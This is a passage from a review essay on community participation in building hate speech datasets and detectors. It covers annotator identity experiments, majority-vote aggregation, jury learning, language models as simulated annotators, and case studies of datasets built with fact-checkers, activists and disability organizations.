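Wong also argues that the research has had little influence outside universities. The most cited paper on hate speech detection had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries. Wong suspects that weak ethical practice helps explain this, but concedes that the review cannot establish the cause. Policy citations are an incomplete measure of influence, because a platform can use a detector that no government document mentions.

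Only one team in the sample created its system together with the communities concerned. That team built CONAN, a 2019 dataset for research on counterspeech, which means replying to hateful content instead of removing it.

### How reuse displaced the people behind CONAN

CONAN relied on workers at non-governmental organizations (NGOs) that respond to online hate. The workers wrote examples of hate speech and replies to them, and non-experts paraphrased the replies to produce more. For two later versions, in 2021 and 2022, NGO workers checked and edited replies that a model had helped to write. The NGO workers used their expertise in these projects, although mostly on tasks that researchers had set.

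For *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched a computer science database in March 2025 and selected 74 studies of counterspeech. Close to half took hate speech or replies from an existing dataset, and 66 per cent of those used a version of the CONAN dataset. Asking experts to write replies was the least common way of obtaining them. In 26 studies, the researchers themselves or other academics labelled or judged the replies. Dinkar and colleagues also applied Delgado and colleagues' participation scale, placing six studies in the "consult" mode and, tentatively, four more in "consult" or "include".

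The NGO workers gradually lost their role in one branch of CONAN. In 2021, researchers took the hate speech from the original dataset and used software to generate new replies. NGO workers evaluated the results but no longer wrote anything. In 2025, another team reused that version's hate speech, which NGO workers had written six years earlier, in a dataset covering Spanish, Basque and Italian. The human contributors to the new dataset were academics and translators, and the NGO workers had no part in it.

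Each team may have had a good reason to reuse the data. Finding suitable organizations takes contacts and money, and researchers in one of the 74 studies said they used crowdworkers because they had no direct access to NGO staff. But a dataset contains only the answers people gave at the time, not their views on a new type of abuse or their objections to a new use of their work. If every team reuses old answers, nobody has to pay for new ones, and the people who gave the original answers have no further influence.

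The word "expert" can make this change hard to see, because some papers used it for NGO workers and others for professional translators or people with a background in computing or linguistics. Dinkar and colleagues also suspect that language models have seen the older datasets during training, though they call this speculative. A model could then score well by repeating a memorized reply.

### What the organizations asked for

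To compare this research with practice, Dinkar and colleagues held focus groups with five British organizations that work on online abuse of women. These were a coalition that lobbies the government, a charity focused on Black women, a charity that supports Muslim and ethnic minority women, a group of young survivors at a small rural centre, and Scottish Women's Aid, which supports victims of domestic abuse. Participants looked at real examples of abuse, mostly from the social network X, and discussed how to respond while the researchers took notes.

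Besides the words of a post, they wanted to know who had written it, when it had appeared and how many people had seen it. The last two mattered because a reply to an old post can bring it new attention. Two organizations favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, but a kinder reply for a young person who might be drifting towards extremism, such as asking him to imagine that the target was his sister.

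The appropriate response also depends on the relationship between abuser and target. Participants who knew about abuse in small communities and ethnic minorities said that the abuser often knows the woman and tries to isolate her by spreading lies or private images. This calls for a different response than dogpiling does, where many people attack one person at once. One organization suggested that a single reply should support the target, inform bystanders and answer the abuser. Some charities forbid their staff to engage with abusers at all.

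The young survivors all wanted AI-written replies to be clearly labeled. They agreed that the software should not appear female, because people might dismiss its replies, but they disagreed on whether it should appear male or have no gender.

Existing datasets can't support most of these requests. About 43 per cent of the studies reviewed did not mention which group the hate speech targeted. None divided gender-based abuse into types such as harassment and dogpiling, and as far as Dinkar and colleagues knew, none recorded whether a reply addressed the abuser, the target or bystanders. No model trained on these datasets, however advanced, can learn to use a gentler tone with abusers who have few followers, because nobody recorded the number of followers.

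The researchers did not test whether replies written to these specifications work better. All five organizations focused on violence against women, a topic the researchers chose because of their own contacts, so groups that deal with racist or anti-gay abuse might have had other priorities. The exercise was itself a consultation, in which the organizations received payment and gave advice that the researchers turned into recommendations. The researchers report no requests for control over a dataset, but the discussion was about how to answer abuse, so participants had little reason to ask who should own the data.

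### An atlas with many community-led projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, gives a much more encouraging picture. The projects come from an earlier collection of 95 and from further searches. Mushkani classes 39 as community-led, the largest category. Another 26 involve co-design, in which participants and developers design a system together, and only six are public consultations.

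The atlas also records the stages at which people took part. One project can appear at several stages.

| Stage or decision | 80 papers | 131 atlas projects |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the system | 8 (10%) | 85 (65%), under "problem formulation" |
| Data collection | No separate count | 37 (28%) |
| The model | 8 (10%) | 16 (12%) in training, 9 (7%) in development |
| Governance | No separate count | 72 (55%) |

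The two sources define their categories differently, but both suggest that participation seldom extends to the model itself. Their findings on the purpose of participation differ sharply, probably mainly because of the atlas's inclusion rule. Mushkani includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions, so testing a product on users without giving them such influence does not qualify. Delgado and colleagues included any AI design paper that reported participatory methods, even if the method was to ask people's opinions once.

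A high share of community-led projects in the atlas is compatible with the finding that most projects only consult. Suppose there were 1,000 participatory projects. In 870 of them, organizers ask for opinions and promise nothing. The other 130 give people documented influence, and communities lead 40 of those. Communities would then lead 31 per cent of the projects in an atlas limited to the 130, but only 4 per cent of all 1,000.

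Neither collection covers every project. Delgado and colleagues may have missed projects in journals, in reports from policy institutes and in papers that used other terms for participation. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and almost half of the projects are in North America or Europe. A local group that keeps few public records, or keeps them in another language, could easily be missing. The atlas also includes doubtful cases, with 25 records given the lowest evidence grade and 24 marked for further review. Some of the difference could reflect real progress, since 96 of the projects began in 2021 or later and the earlier review came out in 2023, but the two samples are too different to measure a trend.

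The atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, so it offers little evidence about the commercial platforms that run much of the world's content moderation. It does show that communities have led AI projects, which someone who read only the 80 papers might doubt. The figure for data collection needs more careful interpretation because it shows the stage at which people took part, not how much power they had. The 37 could include both volunteers who send in examples and a community that decides who may use them.

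## Labelling experiments: whose judgment enters the data and whose is lost

Recruiting annotators from a targeted community changes a dataset only if they label posts differently from other people. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving the same posts to ingroup annotators, who belong to the group a post is about, and outgroup annotators, who do not.

### Members and outsiders in ModelCitizens

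In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts from 828 annotators in the United States. The posts were about women or about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican or Muslim people. Three ingroup and three outgroup annotators labelled each post.

All the posts were machine-written, not taken from a real platform. The researchers took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, an existing collection of such text about minorities. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one harmless. Ingroup annotators checked whether the conversations were realistic, and the 4,302 that passed were added as further posts.

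Annotators rated how harmful each post would be to the group in question on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. A straight annotator therefore had to guess how LGBTQ+ people would react, while a gay annotator could start from his own reaction but still had to generalize to other LGBTQ+ people.

The ingroup and outgroup reached different verdicts on 27.5 per cent of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it *missed harm* when the outgroup finds a post harmless but the ingroup finds it toxic, and *amplified harm* when the reverse happens. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and posts about Black people showed the same tendency. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two were about equally common.

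A platform that relied on outsiders' labels would therefore tend to remove too many harmless posts about gay people and leave up too much abuse of Asian people. Telling outsiders to be more careful would not fix both problems, because the platform would then remove even more harmless posts about gay people.

Showing annotators a conversation around the statement reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Similarly, all eight images of the Argentine poem might not have given Meta's reviewer enough context if the reviewer had never heard gay men use "puto" for themselves.

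Suvarna and colleagues also compared the labels of ten existing AI systems with the ingroup's. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the ingroup's labels on 63.6 per cent of the test posts, which was also the average for the three dedicated toxicity detectors. The average for all ten was about 65.5 per cent. These scores are worse than they look, because only about 40 per cent of the posts were toxic. A program that called every post harmless would have scored around 60 per cent, slightly more than Perspective API's 58.6. The dedicated detectors mostly erred by missing harmful posts, so their low scores are not evidence that they remove too much.

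The researchers then trained a small language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts they had held back.

| Labels used in training | Agreement with ingroup labels |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Suvarna and colleagues see this as support for using ingroup labels, but the table is weaker evidence than it seems. Models were scored against ingroup labels, which gave the model trained on those labels an advantage. Even so, it beat the model trained on everyone's labels by only 0.3 percentage points, or two posts out of 669. It beat the model trained on outsiders' labels by about 19 posts. Most of the improvement over the original model came from training on human labels of any kind.

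Agreement among annotators was also modest, ranging from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ingroup samples were skewed. All of the Jewish annotators were white and nine in ten were men, while 97 per cent of the Black annotators were Christian. The annotators for posts about women included no Latinas. A different sample of the same communities might have labelled the posts differently.

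### Earlier experiments on identity and belief

A team at Google had already found that annotators' identity matters mainly for certain posts. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control group who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform.

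Overall, the groups gave similar ratings. LGBTQ annotators were slightly more likely than the control group to call a comment toxic. African American annotators did not differ significantly from the control group on toxicity, but they were more likely to see threats and attacks on identity and less likely to see insults.

Although the totals were similar, the groups disagreed sharply on some comments. On about 12 per cent of comments, a minority group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages were equal. Four of the five control annotators rated the sentence "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. Another commenter complained that a news story had not mentioned that a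 killer was black and his victims white. All five African American annotators found this toxic, but nobody in the control group did.

The recruitment process may have made the groups more alike. Candidates took a 50-question test, saw an explanation for each wrong answer, and needed at least 75 per cent to qualify. The researchers left ambiguous questions about the two minority groups out of the test, but everyone who passed had still shown they could apply the researchers' idea of toxicity.

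Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group's labels. On the HateCheck test sentences, the model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels did best and the one trained on African American annotators' labels did worst. On ordinary news comments, the order was reversed. The model trained on African American annotators' labels also did worse than the control group's model on harmless comments containing the words "gay" and "queer". A dataset builder who needs annotators who understand queer speech can't substitute members of another minority group.

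Other evidence suggests that what annotators believe can matter more than which group they belong to. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means one score always falls as the other rises. Race had a much weaker effect. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, and their average offensiveness ratings were close, at 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

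The two groups also gave similar ratings to posts in African American English, a dialect that detectors often misclassify as abusive. Annotators' politics made more difference. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a slur that many Black people have reclaimed. A builder who hires by race alone may therefore get a very different dataset depending on which Black and white people sign up. Builders could select annotators by belief instead, but they would then be deciding in advance which opinions about racism count.

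### What a majority vote does to a small group

Even when members see a post differently, their view may not survive aggregation. Suppose 10 per cent of a pool of annotators belongs to the group a post is about, and a dataset builder draws five annotators independently. Members form a majority only if at least three of the five belong to the group. Adding up the chances of three, four and five members gives

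10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the annotators are members.

| Members among the five annotators | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% |

More than half of the posts would have no member among their annotators. Hiring more annotators per post would lower that share but make a majority of members even rarer. The chance of such a majority is 2.8 per cent with three annotators and about 0.03 per cent with eleven.

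Members can still win a vote if enough outsiders agree with them. Suppose all members would call a post with a reclaimed slur harmless, but only 30 per cent of outsiders would. If the pool had no members, a majority of five annotators would call the post harmless 16 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of the pool were members, that would rise to 27 per cent, but the dataset would still record the post as abuse almost three times out of four.

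Dataset builders can avoid this by choosing annotators to suit each post. In ModelCitizens, half of each post's annotators belonged to the group the post was about. That may be why training on the majority vote of all annotators worked almost as well as training on the ingroup's labels.

### Contested posts in HateXplain

Many hate speech datasets lack such a balance, and builders often train models on the majority's label alone. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the effects of this practice in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal.

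The crowdworkers disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In 42.6 per cent of the disputed test posts, nobody chose "normal", and they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. That distinction determines whether a post stays up on a platform that bans hate speech but allows offensive language.

The crowdworkers in these disputes appear to have noticed the same things but judged them differently, so carelessness does not seem to explain their disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that crowdworkers had highlighted as leading to their decisions. Pairs who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as pairs who chose the same label, and some had highlighted identical words.

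The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model from Google. The first learned only the majority's label for each post. The second learned "soft labels", which record the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a vote of two to one became 67 per cent and 33 per cent. The third learned to predict how each of 106 annotators would answer, then averaged those predictions. The first is the standard method and only the other two try to improve on it, although the paper presents all three as fixes that failed.

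| Result on the test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the crowdworkers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Prediction matched an outvoted annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

All three models did far worse on disputed posts, and neither fix narrowed the gap. But accuracy here measures agreement with the majority's label, so a model would lose points for learning the minority's view. The third row is a better test of whether the fixes recovered lost judgments, and its values hardly change.

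The fixes did make the models' confidence more reliable. The standard model assigned a high probability to its wrong answers on many disputed posts. The model of individual annotators assigned much lower probabilities to its wrong answers, so a platform could send posts with low-confidence answers to a person.

HateXplain contains no information about who the annotators were. An outvoted crowdworker may have been the only gay person to label a post about gay people, or may have had an unusual opinion. The results therefore concern annotators who were outvoted, who may or may not belong to minoritized communities. The results also come from one dataset and one fairly old model.

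Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when people label the data. They suggest replacing the choice between "hate" and "offensive" with a graded scale, and asking members of targeted communities to judge posts about those communities, though their experiment tested neither suggestion. Because these members would be reading abuse aimed at themselves, the researchers want them to have fair pay, content warnings, mental health support and a free choice to take part.

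### From separate labels to a simulated jury

The simplest remedy is to keep every annotator's answer, not just the majority answer. Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 of their individual ratings, along with each annotator's group. Anyone who thinks LGBTQ annotators should decide about posts on LGBTQ people can relabel those posts using only those annotators' ratings, which would be impossible if the dataset contained only majority labels.

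Soft labels record how many annotators dissented but not who they were. If one of three annotators calls the Argentine poem harmless, the soft label is 33 per cent harmless, whether that annotator is a trans woman who calls herself "trava" or someone who clicked the wrong button.

Modelling each annotator separately keeps that information. One part of the model learns to read posts, and other parts learn how each person tends to rate them. The model can then predict how each annotator would rate a new post. Someone still has to turn these predictions into a decision, and averaging them all lets the majority view dominate again. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that their third model had this weakness.

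Jury learning makes that last step an explicit choice. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The annotators had also given their gender, race, political views and other details. The system then works as follows:

1. A developer describes who should sit on a jury of twelve, for example six women and six men, with four of the twelve seats for Black jurors.
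2. The software picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
3. For each of them, the model predicts a rating of the new comment from its text, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.
4. The software averages the twelve predicted ratings. In the researchers' tests, an average of 1 or more counted as toxic.
5. It repeats the process with 100 different juries that fit the description, and uses the result of the median jury.

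The jury's composition can depend on the subject, so that the jury for a comment about women's rights includes more women. The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision.

Changing a single seat on a jury can change the verdict. Suppose the model predicts that queer jurors would rate the line from the Argentine poem 0.2 on average, and that other jurors would rate it 2. A 12-member jury with six queer members gives it an average of 1.1, so the line counts as toxic. With seven queer members, the average is 0.95 and the line stays up, so whoever assigns the seventh seat decides the outcome.

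Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from platforms such as Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform. The proportion of non-white members on the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the proportion of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of a standard classifier's decisions, and the reversals tended to concern comments on which the original annotators had disagreed. The test did not show whether the new decisions were better. Most of the moderators were white, and nobody asked the groups represented on the juries whether they wanted to be on them.

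The simulated jurors were more accurate than the standard model but far from exact. For Black annotators, the standard model's predictions were off by 1.12 points on average, and the jury model's by 0.65. On a scale from 0 to 4 with a cut-off at 1, an error of 0.65 points can easily change a juror's vote, although averaging twelve jurors cancels some of the errors.

The people whose ratings train the model don't take part in its later decisions. Unlike a jury of real people, they never see or discuss the new comment. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer can also leave a group out of the jury, and they recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries. They add that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions, and that storing details such as sexual orientation puts annotators' privacy at risk. They do not expect the method to change who holds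 power, but it does leave a visible record of a choice that majority voting hides.

### Language models as stand-ins for group members

Jury learning still needs thousands of ratings from real people. A cheaper method is to ask a large language model what members of a group would think.

The case for using language models to estimate a group's opinion rests on the difficulty of measuring that opinion with only a few annotators. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of a gender group had judged for themselves. The researchers then asked language models and other people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. For women's opinions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

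It is not very hard for a model to match four women at estimating what share of women find a comment toxic, even though the women are reporting their own views, because four yes-or-no answers give an imprecise estimate. Suppose the true share is 60 per cent. One woman's answer amounts to an estimate of 100 or 0 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four independent answers reduces this to 0.06, the same squared error as a model that is always wrong by about 24 percentage points. The average of fifty women's answers would typically be off by only about 7 points.

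People who estimated on a group's behalf did worse than the models and tended to underestimate how many members would find a comment toxic. In ModelCitizens, by contrast, outsiders more often exaggerated the harm in posts about women. The two studies used different posts and questions, so outsiders may not have one consistent bias that a builder could correct.

Amin and colleagues also found that models could become less accurate when they reasoned at length before answering. They think such models shift from estimating what people believe to applying a general standard of toxicity.

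The case against simulated annotators comes from role-play experiments. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 freely downloadable models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, first without mentioning any identity, then as a person of a certain gender, age, race or level of education. They compared the predicted spread of ratings with the spread among real annotators from that group.

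Without an assigned identity, the models were closest to white and college-educated annotators. Assigning one usually helped base models, which have only learned to continue text. It had little average effect on models further trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, because some groups gained and others lost.

Agreement with real annotators fell most on ratings of offensiveness. When instruction-trained models had to answer as Black annotators, their ratings moved further from those of real Black annotators, equivalent to shifting an extra 30 per cent of the predicted ratings one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. The drop in agreement was even larger for Black women. Bigger models matched annotators better overall but were no better at taking on an assigned identity.

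The models seem to have relied on stereotypes. Black annotators found the texts somewhat more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models' ratings overstated the difference by about half. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everyone else did, yet models told to answer as women gave noticeably higher ratings. A moderation system built this way could remove harmless posts on behalf of people who did not object to them.

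These results do not directly contradict those of Amin and colleagues. Estimating what share of women would object is a different task from answering as a woman, and an average is easier to get right than the whole range of opinions. Models may also represent gender more or less accurately than race. The safest reading is that a builder without access to a group could ask a model to estimate the group's average opinion, but should check that estimate against the views of real members before relying on it. Occhipinti and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the largest commercial systems could behave differently. Neither their tests nor Amin and colleagues' comparison with human annotators included profiles based on sexual orientation.

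Researchers do not agree on what a simulated annotator should do. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tests 17 models on hate speech in Bangla, changing only the annotator's stated identity, for example from female to male, and treats any change in the label as bias. That makes sense if annotators are supposed to apply one fixed rule, but if the aim is to learn how women and men see a post, a model that gives the same label for every identity may have failed.

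Amin and colleagues accept that people remain indispensable for some purposes, including small or overlapping groups and cases where participation matters in itself.

### What better labels leave undecided

These experiments do not show that identity reliably predicts one person's opinion. Gordon and colleagues found that a standard model, which predicted the same rating for everyone, was wrong by 0.90 points on average. Adding each annotator's gender, race, politics and other group details reduced the error to 0.81, and adding that person's earlier ratings as well reduced it to 0.61. The earlier ratings improved the predictions about twice as much as the group details did.

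An ingroup label also hides disagreement within the group. Suppose three lesbian annotators give a post harm scores of 2, 2 and 5. The post counts as harmless by either average (3) or majority vote (two to one), although one annotator found it extremely harmful. ModelCitizens prevents outsiders from outvoting members when it sets the ground truth, but a majority of members can still outvote the rest. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a single score for a group cannot capture the range of views within it.

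Annotators might not report their own opinions. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) cites research on data work which found that annotators under pressure tend to put the client's expectations ahead of their own views. A worker who fears losing pay has a reason to guess the expected answer. If that happens often, a diverse group of annotators can produce a dataset that mostly reflects what the client wanted. Comparisons between ingroup and outgroup labels would then understate how much people's views differ.

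The annotators in ModelCitizens were treated better than many crowdworkers, with pay of at least $16 an hour, content warnings and a guide to mental health support, but their role was narrow. The researchers chose the eight groups, partly because the recruitment website had enough members of each. They also chose the statements, the five-point scale and the cut-off for toxicity. An annotator who thought that "Latino" and "Mexican" overlapped too much to be separate groups, or that harm to trans people needed its own category, could not change the design. ModelCitizens warns that bad actors could turn the dataset against the communities it represents, but it doesn't describe any way for annotators to limit who uses the data.

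By the tests for tokenism described earlier, this is consultation. The labels may still be good, and a detector trained on them may treat gay users more fairly than one trained on outsiders' labels. Peter and Devlin reach a similar verdict on projects that collected people's views on how chatbots should behave. In one, about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for the AI company Anthropic. Peter and Devlin say that for its later models, the company adopted only one of the principles the public had voted for.

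## Case reports of datasets built with communities

In most labelling experiments, researchers choose the groups, the posts and the rating scale before the annotators join. Some projects have involved people earlier and let them choose what to collect or rewrite the categories. Of the main cases, only XTREMESPEECH, a 2022 dataset, deals with hate speech on social media. The others concern news reports, images, food and language data, but their organizers faced the same questions as the builders of a hate speech detector: who sets the purpose, who writes the categories, who gets paid, who controls the data afterwards, and who can end the project.

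### Fact-checkers who chose what to collect

Many builders of hate speech datasets search for keywords and send the results to annotators. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) left the search to 13 fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Fact-checkers come across a lot of abuse while investigating whether news stories are true. None of the 13 worked for a social media company or a large media corporation. From the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021, they collected and labelled passages from WhatsApp groups, Facebook, Twitter and other platforms. The dataset has 20,297 passages, roughly 5,000 from each country.

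This method can find abuse that a search for slurs would miss. One Kenyan post suggested that horrible things happen only in "Luo Nyanza", a reference to the Luo ethnic group and a Kenyan province. The remark contains no insult, but a Kenyan reader may take it as a hint that the Luo deserve retaliation.

The fact-checkers sorted passages into three categories. *Derogatory* speech is uncivil towards a group, or towards politicians, the media or the state, and usually warrants a milder response than removal. *Exclusionary* speech calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group. *Dangerous* speech has a reasonable chance of leading to harm and must meet five conditions: it calls for harm, the speaker has great influence over the audience, the audience has fears the speaker can exploit, the target has a history of disadvantage, and the speaker has an influential way to spread the message.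 The researchers thought platforms should usually remove exclusionary and dangerous speech. Attacks on politicians count only as derogatory, so that moderation does not stifle political debate.

The team based these definitions on earlier academic work, including work by one of its members, the anthropologist Sahana Udupa. According to the paper, the fact-checkers took part in every phase, including the design of the categories, but the only change it describes in detail is to the list of targets.

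That change began when the two Kenyan fact-checkers disagreed about posts attacking the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, two large ethnic groups that were in power at the time. One fact-checker labelled them ethnic minorities, because political disputes so often set them against everyone else. The other labelled them indigenous groups. After several discussions, the fact-checkers and the researchers agreed on a new label, "large ethnic groups", and the fact-checkers went through the affected posts again. It became the most common label for targeted groups in Kenya, making up 45 per cent of the total. A rule for combining the original answers could not have produced the new label, because it could only have chosen between the two original ones, and neither fit.

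The fact-checkers often disagreed about severity despite their local knowledge. A second fact-checker labelled 2,500 passages from each country without seeing the first label. Agreement on the three categories was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two labels matched for 78 per cent of derogatory passages, 40 per cent of exclusionary ones and 19 per cent of dangerous ones. Maronikolakis and colleagues point out that the dataset contains no neutral passages, so annotators had only hard distinctions to make. The procedure may also have contributed, because the definition of dangerous speech depends on the speaker's influence and the audience's fears, but the second fact-checker saw only the text.

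The model results give some support to collecting data locally. When the researchers trained a model on passages from India and tested it on passages from Kenya, it identified none of the dangerous ones. A model trained on Kenyan passages scored 55 out of 100 on them. Both sets were in English, so language alone cannot explain the gap. The experiment shows the value of Kenyan data, but not of letting Kenyans choose it, because the researchers did not train a model on Kenyan passages that outsiders had collected.

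The Brazilian dataset has no examples of harmless speech, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect reclaimed language. "Traveco", a slur for cross-dressers, was one of the words that most influenced a model's predictions, but a model trained only on this data cannot learn when such a word is harmless. The researchers did not include neutral posts because the fact-checkers found all the material themselves, and collecting them as well would have added greatly to their work.

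The fact-checkers earned €1.50 for each passage they supplied, or about €30,000 in total. The researchers published the data and warn against using it to pretrain models for real-world tasks, but the warning gives the fact-checkers no way to stop someone who ignores it. The fact-checkers also didn't represent the targeted groups in any formal sense. The research team selected them for their expertise, and both of the Kenyans were men, although almost 400 of the Kenyan labels for targeted groups were for women.

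Three members of the same team later helped create REACT, a collection of hate speech datasets in Afrikaans, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian. For *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) asked people who knew each language and its local forms of hate speech to supply positive, neutral and hateful sentences about a given group, with and without swear words. A model trained on REACT can therefore learn that a sentence with a swear word may be friendly. The researchers fixed the target groups and types of sentence in advance, so the collectors had less say over the data than the fact-checkers did, but REACT may still be the better dataset for protecting harmless speech.

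### Agreeing on categories across countries

The dispute over Kenyan ethnic groups involved two annotators and one country, whereas Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, tried to agree on categories with 79 people from 35 countries. Most were activists, journalists and researchers with experience of feminicide (the killing of women because of their gender) or related issues. News reports on these killings often blame the victim or excuse the killer. The team wanted a dataset of harmful and constructive reporting, which might later help someone build a tool for editors or for activists who monitor the press.

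The researchers drafted the first list of categories from existing guidelines for journalists and translated it from English into Spanish and Portuguese. In December 2024, 50 people met online to label news articles in small groups and discuss the list. The translation immediately caused problems. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and the Spanish version translated this as "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, since norms differ between countries.

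The organizers held separate workshops in Spanish and English rather than settle such questions by a vote, because 60 per cent of the participants were Spanish speakers and could have outvoted everyone else. Gao and colleagues call this *bounding* context, which means deciding what people need to have in common, such as a language, a country or a profession, before they can judge the material together. The 31 people at the Spanish workshop worked in groups that each covered one country, such as Mexico, or one region, such as Central America. The 14 at the English workshop worked in groups that covered whole continents.

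Within these limits, each group aimed for a *tactical consensus*, a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular purpose in a particular place. Software usually needs one set of categories, so people settle on a set they can work with, without having to believe that it holds everywhere. For the Argentine poem, local LGBTQIA+ groups might agree that a detector used in Argentina should not flag "puto" in a call to protest, without settling how Spaniards use the word or whether every gay man in Argentina likes it.

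This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and could build on shared history and similar laws. The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and spent much of their time explaining how their countries differed. One participant from Egypt said that English-language reports there tended to be more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset of English articles would misrepresent the Egyptian press. A shared language is therefore a poor way to define a community when people use it mainly to talk to foreigners.

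The participants changed the categories in several ways:

- They pointed out that photographs can also blame or stigmatize a victim, so the organizers added images to the task.
- They proposed a category for grammar that hides the killer's responsibility, which is common in Spanish-language news.
- A group discussing the Caribbean noted that a mention of machete blows can stigmatize people there by hinting at their social class. The category for "othering", or presenting people as alien, then took such details into account.
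- Participants in Mexico negotiated new categories for the ways in which reports make a killer seem sympathetic.

In one group, the facilitator showed participants an article that the team had already annotated, and they found six problems the team had missed. This is evidence of the participants' expertise, but it is only one example. Gao and colleagues give no figures for agreement between annotators and have not yet reported on a model trained with the data.

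Nobody was paid for the first workshop. Participants in the later ones earned $60, or $100 if they also led a group. Twenty-eight of them (18 Spanish speakers and 10 English speakers) continued labelling articles at home for a further $40 to $190 each. The researchers set these amounts without consulting the participants, on the grounds that participants could not have changed the budget.

In the feminicide workshops, unlike the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the researchers openly asked whether AI should have any role, which gave participants a chance to reject it. One participant hoped that producing the data might teach people enough about biased reporting that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary". However, the researchers describe no vote or written agreement that would oblige them to stop if participants rejected AI.

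Separate workshops also doubled the organizers' work. Portuguese speakers made up 8 per cent of the first workshop, and the team was still considering whether it could hold a separate one for them. If a platform set the same limits on context for slurs, small language groups might have to wait longest.

### A company's contract with three organizations

The feminicide team worked with individuals who responded to an invitation. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) signed contracts with three disability organizations for a project on AI-generated images, which they describe in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. One Kenyan organization works with people who have vision impairments and another with people of short stature. The third represents people with dwarfism in the United States.

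Most of the research team worked for Microsoft. In an earlier review for the company, two disability experts looked at images generated from 662 prompts and found more defects in those of people with dwarfism or impaired vision than in those of other disability groups. Developers need examples of good images to measure or fix such defects. The company's researchers therefore chose the problem and the two types of disability before they approached the organizations.

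Each organization received money for its time. In return it had to assemble a "Community Library" of 400 annotated images and release it as open data. One person from each organization led the work for three days a week over three months, in these steps:

1. The leader chose about ten images that represented the community well and explained each choice.
2. The leader grouped the ideas into themes and discussed them with other members.
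3. Members donated photographs or posed for new ones, and the leader sorted these into themes and sub-themes.
4. The leader described why each image was a good representation and marked up to five important people or objects in it.
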